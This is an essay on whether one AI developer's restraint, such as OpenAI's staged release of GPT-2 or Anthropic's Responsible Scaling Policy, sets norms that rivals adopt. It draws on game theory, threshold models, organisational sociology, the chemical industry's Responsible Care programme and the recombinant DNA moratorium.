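# Whether one AI developer's restraint sets norms that rivals adopt

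## What is the claim that one developer's restraint will spread?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Critics, governments and sometimes the companies' own employees ask them to hold back, for example by delaying a model, keeping it from certain users or turning down a customer. The companies often answer with the someone-else argument, that one developer's restraint achieves little because a rival will build or sell the same thing anyway. The first-mover reply is that whoever holds back first sets a norm that the others come to follow.

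If restraint spreads, a company that gives up some revenue can make a whole industry more careful. Otherwise, it loses the revenue and the public gets the same system a little later, perhaps from a firm that takes fewer precautions. Since 2018, developers have shown restraint, or promised to, often enough to provide some evidence of whether it spreads.

### The companies, and two terms

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and in 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and argues hardest for the first-mover reply. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI weapons, and its laboratory Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Z.ai, also called Zhipu,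 which came out of Tsinghua University; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up.

All five Chinese firms have released models with open weights, as Meta did with Llama. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. One company's decision to withhold a model therefore protects the public only until someone else publishes the weights of a comparable one.

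A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its models and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches one. A threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

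### The someone-else argument

Written out from the developer's side, the argument has three premises:

1. A rival can build the same system soon.
2. The rival will build it whatever we do.
3. Holding back costs us money, customers or our position.

It follows that if we hold back, we lose something and change nothing. Strictly, the argument also depends on the assumption that only the outcome matters, not who brings it about. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, rejects that assumption in one of several reasons for leaving the race that he gives in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*: a developer may decide that destroying humanity is unacceptable for it to do even if someone else will do it anyway. A company that thinks so can accept all three premises and still refuse to take part, but its refusal is then a matter of conscience and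 is no evidence of what its rivals will do.

A stronger version holds that restraint does harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues in its introduction that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation has not yet arisen, though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast of how rivals would behave, which Anthropic has not tested by pausing.

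The fullest case comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of that policy and was also giving personal views. Karnofsky argues in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some unnamed companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would at least alert others to the danger, because a wide grey zone lies between no longer being able to show that a model's risks are low and being able to persuade outsiders that they are high. Anthropic entered that zone in May 2025, when it added stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer show convincingly enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped work in that position would mostly appear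 to be raising a false alarm. The post does allow that pausing alone may be the best option in some future situation.

Other leaders in the industry hold similar views. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI wrote in a report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted in June, that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. All of these companies profit from the conclusion that they should carry on. The conclusion may still be true, but their financial interest is a reason to want evidence for the second premise, which they mostly assert rather than support.

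### Which premise the first-mover reply denies

People who make the first-mover reply can accept that rivals are close behind and that a developer loses a lot by holding back, but they reject the second premise, that rivals will go ahead *whatever that developer does*.

This claim is easy to confuse with other good answers to the someone-else argument. A developer with a long lead can slow down and still finish first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but that answer is about how soon a rival could catch up. Restraint may also free people to do safety research that rivals then use. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a worked example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). In it, the opponent puts everything into speed. If the player puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, and only half of its safety work carries over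 to the opponent. On the numbers Grace chose, the player should still put everything into safety, because the safety work that reaches the opponent is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The opponent does not change its behaviour in this example, so the result is not evidence that restraint sets a norm.

Anthropic's reply is a "race to the top", a competition in which companies feel pushed to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped announcing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might in time become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. It thinks this part of the plan largely worked.

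Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given the most confident version. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the race to the top as proving that a company can behave responsibly, then letting "market-like forces" push its competitors to do the same. Amodei's main example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

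This is testimony from an interested party, and the essay's account of the hiring effect names neither the companies nor the practice, which it calls "X". Being interested in a practice is also far from adopting it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may cite X to show that they fit in, which would mislead other firms about how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence, draws other companies into that race as well as the one over safety, and that its idea of the top in the safety race is still far too low to justify this. Amodei concedes part of the point, saying that the example has more influence when it comes from the leading company, but that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

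### Why rivals might or might not follow

Whether the second premise is true depends partly on what a rival stands to gain by going ahead alone. Grace compares some simple two-player games. In the plain arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds when the other does not takes the other's ten units. In a second game, any building at all also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. These are one player's expected payoffs:

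| Your move | Rival's move | Arms race | With a 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Abstain | 9 | −1 |
| Abstain | Build | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, as the second premise asserts. If ruin is possible, the best move is to abstain if the other player abstains and build if they build. Carlsmith reaches the same structure with different numbers and likens it to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if you rush and win, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You have reason to rush if your competitor is rushing. But if they are holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and can easily be the wrong choice, even for a purely selfish player.

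That helps the first-mover reply less than it seems to. A player who abstains while the other builds gets the worst result in the table, so going first is a bet that the other will follow. The rival must also believe in the danger. Carlsmith grants that a competitor who thinks the risks are unreal will rush regardless, and Karnofsky claims that some companies in today's market are like this. Also, in these games a disaster would harm the builder too, whereas much of the restraint developers have shown concerns harms that would fall mostly on other people, such as victims of hacking or of a weapon. In those cases, a rival's incentives look more like those in the plain arms race.

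History offers some support for the idea that valuable technologies are not inevitable. Grace lists several that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics. Countries have done very little human cloning or genetic modification of humans, despite having no explicit agreement, and early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. But regulators imposed much of the restraint on that list, and the DNA moratorium was a joint decision by a scientific community. None of these cases shows competitors following a single firm that held back first, to its own disadvantage.

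### How Anthropic can hold both positions

Anthropic argues that its example leads rivals to adopt better practices, and also that it cannot reasonably stop alone. These claims are consistent if they concern different practices. The company says it could implement its current safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", but that those it once envisaged for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. Amodei made the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work immediately and unilaterally, while limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies and then among governments.

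Hardly anyone argues that one company's pause would make the others pause. Karnofsky writes that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of policies like the RSP. The best-known campaigners for a pause do not ask one company to pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to be willing to halt that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause before the United States and China do.

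A narrower claim is that practices will spread if rivals can copy them without giving up much, and that these practices may later become law. This is more plausible than the broader claim, but it also raises the suspicion that only the undemanding parts of a developer's restraint spread.

### Three kinds of restraint

The someone-else argument does not apply with equal force to everything a developer might decline to do.

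A developer can also delay or limit a release. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions, and Anthropic has let only approved users access models that are good at hacking. The value of this restraint depends almost entirely on how far behind rivals are. A six-month delay does some good if the next company needs a year to catch up, but very little if a comparable open-weight model appears within weeks.

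A developer can bind itself by a written policy, as with the RSP and the frameworks that came after it. Such a policy may require almost nothing of a company when the company publishes it, because the demanding clauses apply only when a model reaches a threshold. That makes the policy easy to copy, and years can pass before anyone learns whether a company that copied it was serious.

A developer can refuse a class of customer or use, as Google did with its weapons pledge and Anthropic did in 2026 when it rejected terms that the Pentagon wanted. The someone-else argument is strongest here, because a customer with money can take the contract to a competitor that already has a suitable model. The rival gains the sale that the refusing company loses, so it has an immediate reason not to follow.

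### Four questions for each case

Two companies with similar policies may have very little restraint in common, so the same four questions apply to every case.

1. *Did rivals copy the form?* They may have adopted the document, the label or the wording, whatever it does or does not forbid.
2. *Did the copy contain a real constraint?* A real constraint forbids or delays something the developer would otherwise do for profit or speed. A promise to publish a report on a model that the company will release in any case is not one, useful as the report may be.
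3. *Was there costly compliance?* This calls for a recorded case in which a developer gave up money, time or capability to keep its own rule. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead; such a statement counts once someone can point to the decision and what it cost.
4. *Did it last once the first mover or the market changed?* A norm should survive a change of mind by the company that started it.

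Karnofsky gives a good reason to go beyond the first question. If a company with little interest in reducing risk makes a commitment to look good, he expects the commitment to have little or no effect and the company to drop it once it would clearly constrain what the company does. The fourth question also applies when a developer loosens its policy. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's loosening of its own policy in 2026 as an excuse to weaken theirs. If rivals did that, it would show that the first mover's example influences them, though not in the way described in the reply.

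Even good answers to all four questions would not show why the rivals acted. A law, a scandal or a frightening incident can prompt every developer to act at once, and whichever acts first will then look like a leader. Grace points out that people everywhere eat hardly any sand, without anyone leading them, because hardly anyone wants to. Similarly, developers may each hold back a product because they expect it to bring lawsuits, so the order in which they announce their decisions cannot by itself establish imitation. Better evidence would be borrowed wording, a rival's own account of its reasons, or restraint by a company that was under no pressure from a law or incident at the time.

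## How could one firm's restraint change what its rivals do?

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms by which organisations in the same field tend to grow alike. Coercive imitation comes from political influence and the need to be accepted as legitimate. Mimetic imitation is a response to uncertainty, when managers who cannot tell what works copy an organisation they think is successful. Normative imitation comes from the professions, whose members learn the same standards and take them from one employer to the next.

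All three affected the New York public television station WNET, in an example that Harrison (2024) retells in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. When the Reagan administration cut funding for public television, WNET came under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants steered it from many small, autonomous departments towards a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

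AI firms can become more alike without becoming more careful. One firm's restraint could influence its rivals in at least five ways, which differ in what they would spread and in how much rivals would really change their behavior.

### Five routes

A developer may avoid a safeguard because it does not know what the safeguard will cost. If a rival uses it for a year and keeps its customers, that doubt goes away. Developers should therefore adopt cheap safeguards in practice, and not only announce them, even without press attention. But if the first developer to adopt a safeguard visibly loses business, its rivals learn that the safeguard is expensive. DiMaggio and Powell expected copying to be strongest where people are unsure which methods achieve the goal, and fastest where a field has few visible examples to copy. Both conditions hold in AI safety, which favours the first developer to publish,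 whether or not its method works.

Customers, staff and journalists can also penalise a company for lacking something its competitor has, as in the hiring effect that Amodei describes. If restraint spreads mainly through this pressure, well-known companies would probably move first, because they have the most reputation to lose, and they would adopt the measures that outsiders can easily see. A company whose customers and recruits do not care about safety would feel little pressure.

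Staff who change employers take their working habits with them. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations that hire on academic credentials to become more alike. Practices that spread this way should appear where staff move, sometimes before any manager announces a policy. They are more likely to concern things that staff control, such as how to test a model, than commercial decisions such as whether to sell it to an army. The effect should be weak between companies that seldom hire from each other.

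A first mover's policy can also give legislators a text to start from and some evidence that companies can operate under it. Once the policy is law, rivals have to comply whatever they think of the first mover. Adoption should then be sudden and nearly universal within the jurisdiction, but not extend beyond it. It should include companies that ignored the voluntary version and continue even if the first mover changes its mind.

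Finally, rivals may copy a firm's restraint because they want to look legitimate. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt the policies and departments that society expects of them, and gain support by doing so whether or not these work. When such a policy interferes with daily work, the organisation keeps the policy but carries on as before, which they called decoupling. It sets vague goals, avoids collecting data on its performance and makes inspection a formality. This is easiest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they find it much harder to judge what a school has produced, and a developer's safety work is hard to judge in the same way.

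If firms imitate each other to gain legitimacy, similar documents should spread quickly while practice varies widely. The firms need not be acting cynically. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly support a policy often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, so an empty policy can gain some content later. But DiMaggio and Powell held that once a practice has spread far enough, adopting it brings legitimacy rather than better performance, which is a reason to be more suspicious of late adopters than of early ones.

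### When adopting a practice pays

Whatever the route, a rival that weighs costs and benefits will adopt a practice when

*gain in reputation + gain in staff + gain in legal safety > cost.*

In this example, one company is choosing whether to publish a safety policy and whether to delay a new model by three months. The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Publish a policy | Delay a model for three months |
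|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 3 | 60 |
| Staff | 4 | 90 |
| Legal safety | 1 | 60 |
| Total gain | 8 | 210 |
| Cost if no rival does the same | 2 | 300 |
| Net result | +6 | −90 |

The company publishes the policy and does not delay the model, even though outsiders would reward the delay far more. Restraint would therefore seem to be spreading if we counted policies, but not if we counted delays. Even if the policy promised a delay in some future emergency, it would cost the company only 2 now. The company would face the cost of 300 later, when it could reconsider.

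The cost of the delay also depends on what other companies do. A company that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, but each rival that also delays leaves those customers with fewer alternatives. Suppose each rival's delay reduces the cost by 50. The company in the table will then delay once two rivals have, because its cost will have fallen to 200, less than its gain of 210.

### How one company can stop the spread

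Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. It is the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs. Call the company above C, and add four others that gain more or less than C from delaying:

| Company | Gain from delaying | Others who must delay first | Cost at that point |
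|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 0 | 300 |
| B | 260 | 1 | 250 |
| C | 210 | 2 | 200 |
| D | 160 | 3 | 150 |
| E | 110 | 4 | 100 |

A delays on its own. B delays once A has, C delays once A and B have, and eventually all five firms delay. This seems to fully support the first-mover reply.

B's gain could fall from 260 to 240, perhaps because B has settled a lawsuit and needs less legal protection. B's cost is 250 when only A is delaying, so B would then wait for a second company. C is also waiting for a second company, so one company would delay instead of five, although the total gain on offer has fallen by less than 2%. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. For everyone to join, the number of members whose thresholds have been met must exceed the number already acting at each stage. Here only A is acting, and only A has a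 threshold of 1 or less, so the process stops. B and C could restart it by agreeing to move together.

Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. One person breaks a window, a second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the riot ends with a single rioter. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, it would be risky to conclude that every rival was reckless because a norm failed, or that they had all come to share the first mover's values because it succeeded.

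Real people don't follow thresholds this exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or too late, the outcome depended much less on whether a single threshold was missing. This effect was stronger in larger groups, so it is less reassuring for an industry with only a handful of leading developers.

In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people can also drop out, which affects whether a norm lasts. Suppose all five companies in the original table are delaying and A quits. E is now delaying with three others instead of four, so its cost rises to 150, more than its gain of 110, and it quits too. That raises D's cost to 200, and D quits, followed by C and then B. A published policy would not unravel like this, because its cost does not depend on what rivals do.

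### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry provides evidence on what happens after a group of competitors adopts the same commitments. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a set of commitments called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

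The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for emissions. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled none for falling short.

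King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions reports that 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms filed with the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

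Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as the reputational route predicts. So were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members cleaned up faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in one analysis, but the programme had no significant effect in another that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so King and Lenox urged caution about claiming that it did harm.

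The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve more than members, by drawing critics' attention to firms that had not joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

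Later researchers have questioned the method but have not shown that the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that firms chose whether to join. A simple comparison would therefore make the programme look worse than it was if firms that expected to struggle joined to get help, and better if firms already planning to clean up joined. The analysis that showed no significant effect relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, and on production figures so unreliable that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

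Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied, such as local political pressure on another of the firm's plants. In the final version of their study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Most analyses in an earlier version found no average effect, but a few found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found a benefit.

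King and Lenox had proposed that such schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, though certification is not itself a penalty. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had, on average, no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

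The American nuclear industry appears to have done better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, who competed less, and it could pass its findings to a government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

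Responsible Care provides little evidence about whether one company can start a norm, since members adopted it together through their association. It is better evidence that an entire group of competitors can adopt a commitment, report on it every year and pollute no less as a result.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974, molecular biologists made a far more specific agreement about recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, participants at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries about it public. Paul Berg, a Stanford biologist whose group worked with a tumour virus, then organised a committee.

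The committee's letter appeared in *Science* and two other journals in July 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the committee asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, pioneers of gene cloning, also signed the letter, so it restrained some of the people best placed to do the work.

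The idea spread through scientific meetings before the letter came out, as the professional route predicts. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how Daniel Nathans, a member of Berg's committee, outlined the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974 and met with general agreement. David Baltimore, another member, presented them in the United States shortly afterwards. Two European scientists in his audience, who both hoped to use the technique, promptly joined ten other researchers in writing to the European Molecular Biology Organization. They cited the forthcoming letter and asked for safety recommendations and special laboratories.

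The moratorium lasted less than a year. Berg's committee had called for a meeting to discuss the risks, and scientists refined the ban and partly lifted it at that meeting, in Asilomar, California, in 1975, as *Trust in Science* notes. The moratorium was a real constraint because it applied to experiments that people wanted to do, but it covered only a few of them, and nobody who waited was losing customers to a competitor. Because it was a joint decision, its closest equivalent among AI developers would be a brief pause on one kind of training, agreed by the researchers themselves.

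### Telling influence from a common cause

After Bhopal, chemical companies had reason to act whether or not a competitor went first. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public or government distrusted or considered unsafe. AI developers can also face shared pressure, and four kinds of evidence help to separate its effects from one company's influence on another.

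Timing is the easiest sign of influence to check, but also the easiest to misread. A rival that acts soon after the first mover, with no new law or scandal in between, may well be following it. But a rival that publishes a long policy only two weeks later probably started writing it before the first mover acted.

A rival's stated reasons can be more revealing. The European biologists mentioned the forthcoming letter in their own, which is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets. Companies are less likely to credit a competitor, and they have an incentive to say they acted on principle when their lawyers forced the decision. Internal documents and former staff's accounts therefore deserve more weight than press releases.

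Copied wording can show that one text influenced another, particularly if the rival repeats an unusual term or a category that the first mover invented. But both companies may have taken the words from somewhere else. Harrison reports that DiMaggio and Powell described consulting firms as spreading a few organisational models across the country. Governments can also spread a model by issuing a template. Influence and a common cause can work together too. For example, an incident might convince every company that it needs a policy, and the first mover's document might then determine only the format of those policies.

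The most useful evidence is often what rivals were doing beforehand. If a company was already testing its models or withholding them from certain users, a competitor's announcement cannot have caused it to start. King and Lenox could check firms' earlier behaviour because their data began before Responsible Care did and included firms that never joined. If they had looked only at members after 1990, they would have seen falling emissions and might have credited the programme.

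## Did other developers follow GPT-2's staged release?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019. AI researchers then usually published a trained model with its paper, as OpenAI had done with the first GPT in 2018. This time OpenAI published the paper but only the smallest of the model's four versions, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones.

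No law required OpenAI to stage GPT-2's release, and several other laboratories could have built the same model, so the case is a good test of the first-mover reply. It is also unusually well documented. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff, people who followed OpenAI's example and people who undercut it.

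### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The larger versions generally produced more coherent text. At first OpenAI set no schedule and said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to call the approach staged release, meaning it would publish the model in steps and use the time between them to study the effects.

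OpenAI said it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. In OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the delay let the company learn from the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. It also gave researchers and the public time to prepare.

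Competition influenced the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that colleagues read this and concluded that Google was about to do the same thing and would take no special care over the release. They wanted to frame the debate first. OpenAI therefore accepted that a rival could soon build the same system, but hoped to change what the rival did with it.

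Between releases, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied how easily software could detect text from the model after the model had been trained further.

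OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August, OpenAI had suggested that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use. The company also monitored online forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had the skills to do much with it, and thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion. It acknowledged that it could see little of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

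Not all of these findings favoured release, but OpenAI gave weight to the small gain in credibility between the two largest versions and to the lack of strong evidence of misuse. The senior employee also told Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had contributed to the decision.

### Who held back too

Several developers held back models as OpenAI had, and some named OpenAI as the reason. Hugging Face, a conversational AI company committed to sharing its work, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI announced the model. In May it described its policy as "aligning ourselves with OpenAI in not releasing a bigger model until they do". One of its staff told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish a large version first after borrowing so much from OpenAI, and that they expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway.

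AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator that summer. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but said it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the question and was "following their lead regarding release policy for now." A shared fear of fake news is therefore unlikely to explain every developer's caution.

The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, followed OpenAI less closely. In late May their researchers announced Grover, a model that wrote fake news stories, along with software to detect them. They kept the largest versions off the internet but published the complete training code, which OpenAI had not done. They also sent the largest model to researchers who asked for it by email, with little vetting beyond a Google search for the person's name. Rowan Zellers,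 the lead author, believed the detection software was a sufficient defence and the greatest danger was in *not* letting researchers study such models. He told Shevlane he held back because immediate release might "rub people the wrong way".

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, nearly ended OpenAI's staged-release experiment by himself. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, head of OpenAI's policy team, who described how propagandists might use the model. Leahy accepted the concern but still leaned towards publishing.

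Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher told him that GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that OpenAI was trying to establish a habit of caution before anyone built something much more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind immediately, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

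Leahy's decision fits the first-mover reply almost exactly, because the norm persuaded him rather than the danger of the model. But persuading one student took two conversations, and OpenAI could not have done that with everyone capable of the same work. Leahy thought this included most people who had studied AI as undergraduates, if they had the computing power.

Larger companies withheld models too, though their reasons are harder to establish. Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020, citing safety and bias. Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards but did not share it, a decision the senior OpenAI employee attributed to concern about generated text. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind these projects, so the evidence that OpenAI influenced them comes largely from someone at OpenAI. Facebook had also withheld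 a poker-playing program in July 2019, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online. That worry was specific to poker, so Facebook might well have withheld the program without GPT-2's example.

### Who published anyway

On 20 August 2019, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full version. On 22 August, two graduate students at Brown University publicly released one that size.

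In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues said they wanted other researchers to be able to build on the model. They also pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. Their version scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on standard tests, but generally better than the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released. They used about $500,000 worth of donated computing. Aaron Gokaslan thought they had wasted most of it, since the first of their ten attempts was the best. He estimated that a patient person could replicate the model for less than $10,000.

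Google had donated that computing. It also gave Leahy about $43,000 worth and supported the Grover team and researchers at Salesforce. Google wanted people to train large models on its chips instead of NVIDIA's. According to Gokaslan, the Google team was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, to avoid the kind of attention Leahy had attracted. So while Google was withholding some of its own models, another part of the company was helping outsiders undercut OpenAI's delay.

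In September, Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Users could tell CTRL what kind of text to write, for example in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, and CTRL removed part of that difficulty. The Salesforce researchers argued that openness would help people defend against misuse and that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves.

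The Salesforce researchers had also consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and described this as a way of bringing in values from across society. Shevlane found that the staff had supplied a list of questions for the researchers to ask themselves, but had not consulted the member organisations or recommended release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless mention CTRL alongside Grover and Hugging Face when discussing other laboratories' caution. Salesforce had followed OpenAI in writing about its model's risks, but not in delaying release.

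Once comparable models were public, other developers had less reason to wait, and their restraint began to weaken much as threshold models predict. The Grover team released its largest model in September, saying this could do little harm now that other large models were available. In October Google openly released T5, an 11-billion-parameter model for tasks such as translation and summarising.

OpenAI kept to its plan and released the full GPT-2 in November. It acknowledged then that larger models had come out since August. It said it had continued the staged release to give developers of future models a complete test case to learn from, so by that point the plan served more to finish the test case than to protect the public.

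Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. Someone with bad intentions would have had to wait roughly four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. Without OpenAI's delay, that person could have downloaded the original on the first day.

### What following cost

Withholding a model was a mild constraint on academic researchers, who earn citations and jobs by publishing and whose colleagues expected them to share what they built. The companies that followed OpenAI gave up less, since Hugging Face expected the wait to be short and AI21 could still show what it had made by releasing a smaller version.

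NVIDIA's restraint coincided with its self-interest. In August 2019 it published the code for training a GPT-2-like model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the model itself. A senior OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. But NVIDIA sells the chips used to train such models, so it gained from making training easier and would have gained little from giving away a finished model that people could use instead of training their own.

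Shevlane records no company that lost a sale or cancelled a product to keep to OpenAI's schedule. The best example of a developer who sacrificed something to comply is Leahy, who had put hundreds of hours into his project and gave up the attention he would have received for publishing it. The public benefit was small, because his model turned out to be much weaker than the real GPT-2.

Whether people complied also depended on where they worked. Companies review papers before publication and can tell their staff not to release something. They also employ lawyers, press officers and policy specialists, who tend to worry about dangerous releases, and some of whom were in touch with their counterparts at OpenAI. University departments have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. The field also includes hundreds of separate organisations, and most of the techniques needed to copy a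 model are already published when it appears. A norm that appealed to a few corporate managers could therefore spread among companies and still fail.

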